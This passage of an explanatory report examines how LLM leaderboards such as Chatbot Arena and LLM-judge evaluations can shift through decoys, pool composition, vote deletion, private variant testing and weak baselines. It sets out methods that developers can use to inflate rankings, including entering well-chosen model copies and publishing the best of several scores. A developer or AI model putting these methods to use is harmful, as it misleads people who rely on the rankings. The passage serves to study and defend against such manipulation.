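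A judge who sees only two answers at a time never sees a decoy alongside both of the others, so the classic attraction effect cannot occur in Chatbot Arena votes or in standard AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard comparisons. It can occur when a judge ranks several answers at once. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), for example, includes prompts that ask an AI judge to rank seven answers. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reranked 713 pools of eight candidate answers. Its questions had correct answers, so a decoy should have less influence on the judge than it would in matters of taste.

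An evaluator can split a ranking of seven answers into 21 pairwise preferences. If a decoy led the judge to rank B above A, the evaluator would record a win for B over A, with no sign that the decoy was responsible. Collecting more prompts would not remove the bias if the decoy consistently resembled B. An older version of model B might be such a decoy, because its answers could be similar to B's but slightly worse. Valkanova and Yordanov describe a similar risk in recruitment, where an outdated copy of a person's CV could act as a decoy for the current one.

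None of these experiments tested decoys on people rating AI answers or on AI judges ranking them, so the size of any effect in AI evaluation has to be estimated by analogy. If two models were level and a decoy shifted preferences by 9 percentage points, as in the original experiment, one would gain a lead of about 63 Elo points. A shift of 1 percentage point, closer to the wine result, would produce a lead of about 7. The smaller figure seems more plausible for ordinary written answers, which differ in many ways and aren't described by two numbers. Judges who see numerical scores beside each answer would be closer to the conditions of the original experiment.

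Earlier answers might also influence a judge who sees only two at a time. After several poor answers, a mediocre one may look good. Sun and colleagues found that changing the purchases described in a prompt shifted AI models' choices on a later, neutral question. An AI judge avoids this problem if it starts a new conversation for every comparison, but a person who rates many pairs in one sitting will remember earlier answers.

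### Comparing answers or grading them separately

Even without a third answer, seeing two answers together can change what a judge pays attention to. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had AI judges either compare two answers directly or grade each one separately, with the higher-graded answer winning. They used 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary answers from MT-Bench and 319 deliberately misleading pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer followed the instructions and the other looked impressive but did not follow them. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict.

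| Judge | Misleading pairs, separate grades | Misleading pairs, direct comparison | Ordinary pairs, separate grades | Ordinary pairs, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

On the misleading pairs, all four judges did worse when they compared the answers directly. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than guessing, so the impressive but wrong answers were misleading it. The gap was only 2 points for GPT-4o, the best judge on these pairs, and it may be even smaller for current models.

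Direct comparison did better on the ordinary pairs, but ties may explain part of this advantage. People could call a tie on MT-Bench, and Jeong and colleagues used the judges' raw grades there, so two equal grades may have counted as a tie even when people had a preference. On the misleading pairs, the researchers used finer grades based on the judge's probabilities, which makes ties much less likely.

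Jeong and colleagues suggest that direct comparison draws attention to superficial differences, such as fluency or an authoritative tone. The judges often noticed the more serious problems too. The researchers checked 100 wrong verdicts by hand, and in 64 of them the judge's explanation accurately described the weaknesses of the answer the judge chose.

If this explanation is right, the opponent affects which qualities decide a comparison. A model that writes polished but careless answers would gain more from its polish against a baseline that writes plainly than against an equally polished one. Accuracy would be more likely to decide the second comparison.

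As a remedy, Jeong and colleagues had the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them. On the misleading pairs, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same as when it graded each answer separately. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 85.9% to 86.2%. On the ordinary pairs, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 3 points and GPT-4o's was almost unchanged.

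## Can adding or removing other models change who leads?

Even when judges see only two answers at a time, adding a new model can change which of two older models ranks higher, because a model's score depends on its results against all its opponents. If the new model is an easier opponent for one of the two than for the other, the first gains on the second, even though no judge has changed their mind about either. This is how the added copy of X put B ahead of A in the four-model example.

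### How a new entrant moves two other models

If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, adding a new AI model would not change the existing models' scores, apart from chance variation. Each existing model would beat the new one about as often as the scores predict. Their order can change only when results depart from these predictions.

Suppose A and B both have a rating of 1,400, and each has met 50 opponents of about its own strength. A new model, Z, enters, and its results give it a rating of 1,300. At those ratings, A and B should each beat Z 64% of the time, but A wins 70% of the time and B only 58%, perhaps because Z is weak at the programming tasks on which A excels. Because each model has only one score, the rating system can't account for A's particular advantage against Z, and the best fit raises A's score and lowers B's. If every pair has the same number of votes, A ends up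 about 1.6 points ahead. If ten models like Z enter, A's lead is about 14 points, twice the gap between first and second place in Arena's November ranking.

This happens whether a leaderboard publishes average win rates or Bradley-Terry scores, since the two usually rank models alike. *DashArena* (2026), which ranks eight models by the interactive data dashboards they build, got the same order from both.

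In elections where each voter names one favourite, a new candidate tends to hurt the candidate it most resembles by splitting the vote. Bakshi and colleagues saw a mild version of this when AI judges picked the best of three answers. Over many prompts, a near-copy took votes mostly from the option it resembled. Pairwise leaderboards don't split votes this way. A new model helps the models that beat it more often than their scores predict, and these can include models closely related to it. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, identify conditions under which developers gain by entering copies of their own models.

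### Ten copies of a third model

In *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026), Eve Fleisig and colleagues tested how far adding a well-chosen model can move another model on the leaderboard. They used a public set of about 106,000 Chatbot Arena votes from the summer of 2024, covering 55 models. For each model, they looked for the other model whose duplication would help it most. They then added up to ten copies of that other model, gave each copy the original's results, and refitted the scores, leaving all the original votes unchanged.

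One model rose 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Gains of one to seven places were more typical, and the average was 2.7. Models that started at similar ranks sometimes gained very different numbers of places.

Finding the best model to copy takes little effort, because there are only 55 candidates and the votes are public. The calculation for all 55 took less than five minutes on one processor. Anyone trying this would also need an entry that performs like the chosen model, which is easiest if that model's weights are public.

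However, adding ten copies is a large intervention. The average model in this set appears in about 3,900 votes, so ten copies with full records would add about 39,000 votes to the original 106,000. The copies also repeat any error in the original's record. With about 70 votes per pair on average, an observed win rate can easily be 6 percentage points too high or too low, and ten exact copies repeat that error ten times. Real copies would receive new votes, so some of this error would average out. The 15-place gain is therefore best read as the upper end of what this kind of attack could achieve on this set of votes.

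Fleisig and colleagues did not try the method on a live leaderboard for ethical reasons. They expect similar effects on Arena's smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, which have about as many votes as their dataset. The main text ranking is much larger, with 427 models. Keeping the same proportion of copies there would take about 78 copies instead of ten, and each would need correspondingly more votes.

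The researchers varied the number of votes from a quarter to twice the size of the original set. The gain from ten copies stayed nearly constant and even rose slightly, provided the copies' records grew with the data. They conclude that a larger leaderboard is harder to move only in proportion to its size. The test is weaker for sets larger than the original, which the researchers made by resampling existing votes. Resampling adds no new information, so the test cannot show whether many more real votes would have removed some of the chance results that the copies benefit from.

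### How much existing rankings depend on the pool

Models already in the pool can also change one another's places, even if nobody inserts copies. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family at a time, such as all the Claude models, fitted the scores again, and compared the order of the remaining models with their order in the full data. A model's most influential family moved it by one to four places, up or down. For instance, the presence of other Gemma models raised one version of Gemma 2 by two places, and other Claude models did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet. The Claude family had the strongest effects overall, probably because its best model had taken part in 14,000 votes, more than any other model.

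Removing a family also removes a lot of votes, and any ranking shifts a little when it loses data. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of votes at random, which reproduced only some of the movement. The boosts from the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families were larger than random removal could produce.

They then repeated the test with single models. The presence of one other model raised 42% of models by at least one place, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone raised six models by one to three places. For 38% of models, adding or removing one competitor had a larger effect than removing random votes. Some of the effects behind that 38% figure could be chance, because the researchers ran only five random removals for each comparison, while each model had 54 competitors that might turn out to be influential.

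Unusually lopsided results between related models might have distorted the whole ranking, so Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for them in their much larger set of votes. The average model moved by 2.2 Elo points, and none moved by more than 8 points or three places. The correction had little effect because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. This check addresses only one way Bradley-Terry can fail, but together with the family tests it suggests that the ordinary make-up of a pool shifts most models by a few places at most.

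### Why models below a cluster move most

A small change in score can move a model several places, because rank depends only on how many models score higher, not on how far ahead they are. If ten models are within 20 points above model A, a gain of just over 20 points moves A up ten places, but if the next model is 30 points above, the same gain doesn't change A's rank. Scores at the top of Arena's November ranking are close together, so a model just below that group could pass several others with a very small gain.

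Fleisig and colleagues looked for features that predicted how much each model gained from the added copies. The best predictor was the number of models up to 50 points above it, followed by the distance to the model immediately above, with a smaller distance allowing a larger gain. The third was how much a model's win rate varied between opponents. A model with uneven results probably beats some opponents unusually often, and copies of those opponents help it.

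These and eight other features explained 56% of the variation in gains. That figure probably overstates how well they would predict gains for other models, since the researchers calculated it on the same 55 models they used to estimate the relationship.

### Removing votes and removing models

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that deleting two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change the leader. Removing two of GPT-4-1106-preview's losses moved it from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

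Those two losses decided first place, though both were to models with no chance of leading. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost once to Vicuna-13B, which ranked 43rd, and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. Such upsets carry extra weight in a Bradley-Terry fit because losing to an equal opponent leaves a model half a win short of expectations, while losing to one it should beat 90% of the time leaves it 0.9 of a win short.

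This is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers searched for the most damaging votes after seeing all the results. A few votes can always decide a near tie, so the test mostly measures how close the leaders are. On MT-Bench, changing the leader required deleting 92 of the 3,355 human verdicts. Huang and colleagues attribute this to MT-Bench's expert judges and carefully designed questions, but it also has only six models, so any two are less likely to have nearly equal scores.

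*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended this approach. Its method estimates how much each match affects the scores, selects the most influential matches, and then refits the scores to confirm the effect. On the same 57,477 votes, it needed five deletions to change the leader, while deleting votes at random barely affected the ranking. Making two models swap places by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes on average as a simple swap.

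The researchers also found that adding nine matches was enough to change the leader, even though the higher-rated model won every one. The change therefore came entirely from the choice of which models to compare.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues found broader effects when they deleted all matches involving the most influential model in each of several datasets.

| Dataset | Share of matches removed | Models that moved | Largest move |
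|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 6.2% | 25 | 5 places |
| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places |
| MT-Bench, human verdicts | 30.3% | 0 | 0 places |

In the first row, the 63 remaining models included the 28, five of which were in the top ten. The ten-place move is much larger than the shifts of up to four places that Fleisig and colleagues found. One likely reason is that scores in this older set are noisier, because it has only about 1,800 votes per model, less than half as many as theirs. Losing 6.2% of the votes at random would also have made some neighbouring models swap places.

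Removing a model tended to have a larger effect when that model had played more matches. The correlation was only 0.41, but it was the strongest of the four features the researchers examined, and it fits the large effect of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the other study.

### Benchmarks that combine many tasks

The same problem can arise without a judge. HELM, a large collection of language tests, scores every model on each task and then ranks the models by how often they beat one another across tasks. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) illustrates the problem with nine tasks and three models, here called P, Q and R, and then adds a fourth, S.

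| Number of tasks | Order before S enters | Order after S enters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Without S, P and Q tie for first place, each winning 10 of 18 comparisons. Q beats S on all nine tasks, but P beats it on only six, so adding S puts Q in the lead with 19 wins out of 27 to P's 16. The original three models keep the same order on every task, and P still beats Q on six of the nine.

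Zhang and Hardt measured how much this could change 11 real rankings of language models, code models and image generators. They took the top fifth of the models in each ranking and ordered them using only their results against one another. They then searched the other four fifths for the set of models that would change this order most. In more than half of the rankings, at least one top model moved by half the length of the list or more. In one ranking of image generators, the added models reversed 40% of the pairs.

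Some of these lists are very short. The image rankings have 26 models, so the top fifth contains about five, and a move of half that list's length is two places. The added models also represent a worst case, although the search was approximate and could have missed more damaging sets.

The more the tasks disagreed about which models were best, the more the added models could change the order, with a correlation of 0.61. A benchmark that repeated one task many times would be perfectly stable but would measure only one thing. Preference-based evaluations face a similar trade-off. If every prompt produced the same ranking, adding a model could not change the order of two others, but there would be little reason to use more than one prompt.

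### Giving less weight to low-ranked models

Fleisig and colleagues suggest that leaderboards could refuse to accept many similar models at once. They also propose scoring with the Dowdall rule instead of the Borda count. Under the Borda count, moving from 40th to 39th place on a ballot is worth as much as moving from second to first, so a large number of weak entries can add many points to the models above them. Under the Dowdall rule, places near the bottom matter very little because a model gets one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on.

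The Pacific island state of Nauru uses the Dowdall rule, and Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count for some elections. Political scientists cited in the paper found that people in both countries nominated extra candidates for tactical reasons, but that this seemed far less effective in Nauru.

Arena's votes contain no full ballots to score, so the researchers ranked the models by their head-to-head records and gave more weight to wins by highly ranked models. If r is a model's rank, the weight is

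weight = (1 − β) + β / r

With β at 0, every win counts equally, as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, and with β at 1, the weight is 1/r. The table shows the largest gains that models could get from added copies and how closely each version agreed with the ordinary ranking, measured by Kendall's tau.

| β | Largest gain | Average gain | τ with ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
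| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | .993 |
| 0.50 | 10 places | 2.63 places | .974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | .946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | .852 |

The researchers prefer a β of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. A β of 0.50 looks at least as good, because it reduces both the largest and the average gain. It also reverses only about 19 of the 1,485 pairs in the ordinary ranking, versus about 40 for a β of 0.75. Pure 1/r weighting makes the average gain much larger than it is under the ordinary method.

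The weights themselves depend on the pool. If ten copies overtake a model in fifth place, it falls to 15th, and under pure 1/r weighting its wins count a third as much as before. Weighting also means that the scores no longer reliably predict who would win. Suppose the models in first and second place are evenly matched. If each win carries the winner's weight, pure 1/r weighting counts the first model's wins twice as heavily as the second's, which makes the first look like a two-to-one favourite with a lead of 120 Elo points. With β at 0.75, the false lead is still about 82 points.

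Earlier evidence on the Dowdall rule is mixed. In the test by Rofin and colleagues, it did slightly worse than Borda on GLUE (9.1 changes of order per run, compared with 8.0) and slightly better on SuperGLUE (4.2, compared with 5.4). They added ordinary systems in random order, whereas Fleisig and colleagues chose copies to do as much damage as possible. Weighting by rank may therefore limit the damage from deliberate attacks without making a leaderboard much more stable as new models arrive.

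## How have entry, matching and retirement rules shaped Chatbot Arena's rankings?

Chatbot Arena's rules determine which models enter its pool, how often each is compared with the others and when it leaves, so the pool keeps changing even without deliberate attacks. In 2025, researchers accused the site of applying these rules in ways that favoured a few large companies. Their paper and the site's reply contain much of the public evidence on how such rules affect a ranking.

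### The rules in late 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. Arena ranks a model only if the public can download it or use it through an app or API, or will be able to within two weeks. For a public model, Arena collects at least 1,000 votes and publishes the rating once it settles. The developer can't stop the test once it has begun.

Arena treats unreleased models more flexibly. A developer may enter one under an anonymous label, and Arena reports the result privately and removes the model from the site. The developer may test several variants if Arena has the capacity, and may withdraw any of them.

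Every match includes at least one public model, and up to 80% of matches can also include an unreleased one. Public models "typically" have equal chances of selection, but Arena adjusts those chances to protect the ranking and give visitors a better experience. Arena may retire a model if, for example, a newer version exists or several developers offer cheaper and better models.

### An audit by a competitor

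*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 2 million matches with the site's published statistics on 243 models from 42 developers. The public records leave out unreleased models, so the researchers sampled 5,864 matches between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. On the main leaderboard, they attributed 10 private variants to Google, 7 to Amazon and 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. They found another 16 Meta variants on the leaderboard for questions about images. Some attributions rest on a single answer, and models can be wrong about who made them, but Arena's published response did not dispute the count.

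Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a Canadian developer whose models compete on the site. They disclose this and say the study began after they noticed how rarely one of Cohere's models appeared in matches. The Decoder pointed out that Cohere may be hurt by rules that favour larger American companies.

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed privilege of a few developers. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, did publish rules for unreleased models, but Arena also promised that a future version would say explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules had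 not made this clear. The audit found no private models from academic laboratories, but it can't show whether Arena turned laboratories away or none asked.

### Publishing the best of several scores

If a developer enters several identical copies of one model, the copies will get slightly different ratings because different visitors judge them on different prompts. A developer who publishes only the highest rating will overstate the model's performance on average, even though every test was fair.

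The size of this gain depends on the number of votes. When a model's opponents are about as strong as it is, the standard error of its rating after n votes is

(400 / ln 10) × 2 / √n ≈ 347 / √n

After 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 Elo points. To estimate the gain from picking the best of N copies, Singh and colleagues multiply the standard error by √(2 ln N), which gives 17.7 points for 50 copies. This formula slightly overestimates the gain, because the highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or about 14 points here. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points for the same numbers of copies and votes, so it and Singh and colleagues nearly agree on this case.

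*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent estimates of the gain from testing variants whose true ratings differ. Its summary of findings gives about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but its main text and appendix give about 50 points from 20. The appendix's formula produces the lower figure if the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 points. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a standard deviation of about 46. The abstract of the final conference version mentions neither figure. Arena fairly objected that the researchers had chosen the standard deviation arbitrarily, but its response did not include the private scores, which would show the real value.

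Much of the gain in such a case would also be real. If the variants' true ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant received 3,000 votes, the best observed rating out of 50 would be about 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points would reflect a true advantage in winning Arena votes, and the other 4 would be luck. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. But a rival that enters one typical variant gets no such help, and the variant that wins the most Arena votes may not be the best at other work.

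Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. Each rating had a margin of roughly 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, so the gap is not evidence of a fault in the ratings. It does show how a developer can gain by entering two copies and keeping the higher score. With this much noise, the average gain is about 6 points. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

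Arena correctly adds that the luck fades as new votes arrive, though only gradually if the votes from the private test still count. A lucky gain of 14 points after 3,000 votes would shrink to about 7 points by 6,000 total votes and to 1.4 by 30,000.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and one of its models, Maverick, took second place on Chatbot Arena. The version ranked there, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one people could download. The site's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). They released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's match results for public review, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update their rules.

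The rating may have been accurate for the model that earned it, but readers could easily apply it to a different model with the same name, and more votes would not have solved this problem. A later version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* required developers to keep a listed model unchanged. Under the current rules, a developer that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one tested. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

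### Entering copies of one's own model

Singh and colleagues' first recommendation is to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. Work by Hays and colleagues suggests this would not remove the advantage of entering many similar models. They assume every copy is public, but that a developer benefits mainly from its highest-ranked one.

Hays and colleagues simulated new votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, treating Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. They then added one to five copies of a model and recorded the rank of the best copy. A single extra copy raised some models by seven places or more.

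The votes in this simulation follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the copies can't benefit from uneven results against particular opponents, as copies of a well-chosen third model can. Nearly all the gain comes from taking the highest of several noisy scores. Each copy also gives the other models a new opponent, which moves their scores slightly up or down, but the researchers prove that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes.

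The gains were largest on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which average fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. They were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair, and close to zero for the best and worst models. In principle, a developer could gain much more by entering many copies of a model. Suppose ten developers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies instead, its chance rises to 10 in 19, or about 53%.

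Hays and colleagues' remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models and prevents any model from scoring higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks the first one higher. If the first scores 1,052 and the second 1,069, the second is lowered to 1,052. If the scores are reversed, neither changes. Either way, the developer's best score is the first copy's score, as if it had entered only that copy. In the simulations, this cut the average gain from copying to about zero, although a few models still gained up to about two places.

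The method also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers made moderate mistakes in ranking their own models. Serious mistakes do more harm, because a bad model placed first would lower all the developer's other models in the ranking. One variant therefore ignores the developer's order when the votes clearly contradict it. A developer could still cheat by entering copies one after another and ranking each new copy first until one did well by chance. The method also doesn't address uneven results between particular models, since the theory behind it assumes there are none.

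### Unequal matching

In Singh and colleagues' sample, GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of 100 matches on 28 February 2025, and a private Google model called enigma appeared in 52 of 152 (34%) on 31 January. The highest daily rate for any model from Reka, a small developer, was 5 of 151 (3.3%). Each figure is the developer's highest daily rate for any of its models, which exaggerates the rates of developers with many models, just as picking the best of several ratings exaggerates a model's strength. But chance can't explain a tenfold gap. Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors prefer this.

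If the Bradley-Terry model is right, unequal matching affects only the precision of the ratings. A chatbot with ten times as many votes has a standard error about a third as large, but its rating is no higher on average. If Bradley-Terry is wrong, matching rates can change the ratings themselves, as in the earlier example where A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C only 55%.

| Pair with ten times as many votes as the others | Result |
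|---|---|
| None | B and C level |
| B and C | B leads C by 60 points |
| A and B | C leads B by 33 points |

The judges' preferences are the same in all of these rows. Giving every pair equal weight, as Arena does, would make B and C tie again. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site improved this method in July 2025 and its confidence intervals became wider, because a few votes on rare match-ups now count for more. Arena says that its scores are unbiased regardless of how often it matches each pair. That is reasonable if "unbiased" means that the scores are those that equal matching would give in the same pool, but weighting can't supply votes for pairs that were never compared.

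More matches also give a developer more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%. Arena said the paper put open models' share at 8.8% when it was actually 40.9%. The lower figure left out models that anyone can download but that aren't fully open source, such as Llama and Gemma. The revised paper gives 8.9% for 41 open-source models and 29.7% for 83 other downloadable ones. Together that is 38.6%, so little of this disagreement remains.

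To test whether the data help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from Arena. Their win rates on Arena-Hard, with Llama 3.1 8B as the baseline, were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. The benefit did not carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena objected to the paper calling the Arena-Hard increase a 112% gain, since no people voted on the answers. The experiment suggests that Arena data help with Arena's kind of prompt, but it doesn't show how many rating points a leading model would gain from them.

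The 112% gain also depends on the baseline. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same improvement would raise the win rate against an opponent 200 Elo points stronger from about 9% to 24%, a relative gain of 171%.

### Retirement

By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models were taking part in few or no matches, while the site officially listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues call the 205 "silently deprecated", but at least nine of them must have been on the official list, because the two groups add up to 252. So between 158 and 196 models had mostly or entirely dropped out without notice. About 20% of proprietary models were still active, compared with 11 to 12% of open ones.

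A retired model keeps its old votes, but comparing it with newer models through shared opponents works only if the prompts stay similar. On Chatbot Arena, non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and the votes for a model retired early predate most of this change.

Singh and colleagues simulated the problem with four models and two tasks. Model B beats model D in 90% of matches on task 1 but only 20% on task 2. Most matches in the first half use task 1, and the second half shifts towards task 2. In one version all four models stay, and in the other D retires halfway. The table shows a simplified calculation from the paper's win rates, which assumes a complete switch from task 1 to task 2 and weights every pair equally. Each figure is a model's average win rate against the other three.

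| Model | Task 1 only | Task 2 only | Both tasks, D stays | Both tasks, D retires after task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48.3% | 66.7% | 57.5% | 54.2% |
| B | 71.7% | 40.0% | 55.8% | 67.5% |
| C | 53.3% | 30.0% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| D | 26.7% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 26.7% |

Retiring D changes the order from A, B, D, C to B, A, C, D. D falls because it can no longer raise its score on task 2. B passes A because it keeps its easy wins over D from task 1 and never faces D on task 2. In the paper's own simulation, retirement also lowers A and D and raises B and C. Equal weighting doesn't fix this, because the matches against D on task 2 never took place.

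The researchers treat the ranking with all four models present throughout as the true one. Someone who cares only about today's prompts might disagree, since D comes second on task 2 alone. The win rates change far more between tasks than they probably would in practice. The researchers do not estimate how much retirement has changed Chatbot Arena's real rankings.

Retirement can also leave too few links between old and new models. If two groups are never compared with each other, the votes can't be used to estimate the gap between them. In a second simulation, with seven models and 2,000 matches, the researchers restricted which pairs could be compared, and four of the seven models were ranked in the wrong place. They did not show that Chatbot Arena's pool had split in this way, but having few links makes estimates less certain even without a complete split. If a new model is linked to an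 old one only through a chain of four comparisons, each with an independent standard error of 10 points, the estimated gap between the two has a standard error of 20 points.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. By October 2026, Arena's rules had fully met one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish all scores, including those of private variants | Developers can withdraw unreleased models, and their results stay private |
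| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed number, only Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such requirement |
| Choose the matches that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena had also promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model collected 2,000 fresh votes. The "preliminary" label it introduced in September 2025 applies more broadly, to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, but its end point is vaguer, because it lasts until there are "enough" fresh votes.

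A simpler solution would be to discard the votes from private tests when a model is released. Hays and colleagues note that lucky test scores would then give no advantage. Arena has shown that it can limit scores to recent votes. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast from 1 July onwards.

The rules on matching have become less specific. In April, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cited more frequent matches for new and leading models as an example of its adjustments. The October version drops the example but does not say that the practice has ended.

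The mix of prompts has changed again. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into matches between two randomly chosen models, and votes from these matches have counted towards the rankings since May. According to the changelog, the new prompts tend to be longer and harder and to involve more coding. Visitors in these matches also favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same developer as the one they had been chatting with. Arena estimates and removes both biases when it calculates the ratings, but it has no votes showing how models that retired before March would have handled the new prompts.

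## Can a weak opponent make a model look more capable than it is?

A weak opponent can make an ordinary model look impressive. A leaderboard at least compares all its models within one pool, but a research paper or product launch often reports a single win rate against an opponent the developer chose.

### Two win rates with no link between them

Suppose one developer reports that model A wins 75% of its comparisons with model X, and another reports that model B wins 60% against model Y. A's higher win rate doesn't show that A is better than B, because X may be a weaker opponent than Y.

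Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's odds of beating baseline X are 3 to 1, and B's odds of beating baseline Y are 1.5 to 1. If Y's odds of beating X are r to 1, then B's odds of beating X are 1.5r to 1, and A's odds of beating B are 2/r to 1.

| Y beats X | A's expected win rate against B |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 67% |
| 67% of the time | 50% |
| 80% of the time | 33% |
| 90% of the time | 18% |

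The reported figures of 75% and 60% are the same in every row. If nobody has compared X and Y with each other or with the same third model, readers can't tell from these two results which row is correct.

Comparing X with Y directly solves this problem but adds another source of error. With 100 comparisons, the estimated gap between X and Y has a margin of error of about 72 Elo points either way, so A and B would have to be far apart for anyone to rank them with confidence. The calculation also assumes similar prompts and judges. If A won on programming tasks and B won on letters, comparing X with Y on either kind of task would not be enough.

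### How an opponent can be weak

An opponent can be weak because it is a poor model, or because the evaluators did not get the best performance from a good one. The table lists six common weaknesses and what a reader could check for each.

| Weakness | What to check |
|---|---|
| Outdated | The opponent's exact version and release date, and whether stronger models were available at the time of the test |
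| Badly prompted | Whether the evaluators published the prompts for both sides and worked equally hard on each |
| Untuned | Whether the opponent had any training in following instructions, and how many settings the evaluators tried for each side |
| Length-limited | The average length of both sides' answers, and any limit on output |
| Given less time or information | Both sides' reasoning settings, tools, files and working time |
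| Drawn from an unrepresentative group | How the evaluators chose the people or models, and whether they were working under normal conditions |

Researchers can end up comparing their system with a weak opponent without acting in bad faith. Those who have spent months improving their own system will know how to get good results from it, but may run the opponent with its default settings.

Prompting alone can noticeably change a model's win rate. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's comparison of AI models with human professionals, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 a general prompt to check its work, turn its documents into images and inspect the layout. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, which is worth about 35 Elo points near an even match. An evaluator who gave such a prompt to only one of two equal models could therefore create a lead five times the gap between first and second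 place in Arena's November ranking.

### Vicuna and "90% of ChatGPT's quality"

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (March 2023) announced Vicuna-13B, a small open model made by further training Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. The announcement said that Vicuna achieved more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and outperformed LLaMA and Alpaca, another model based on LLaMA, in more than 90% of cases. LMSYS marked both figures with an asterisk and, in a note, called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

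The two 90% figures measure different things. GPT-4 read Vicuna's answer and one opponent's answer to each of 80 questions and graded both out of 10. The "90% of cases" is the share of questions on which GPT-4 preferred Vicuna. The "90% of the quality" is Vicuna's total score divided by its opponent's.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
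| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

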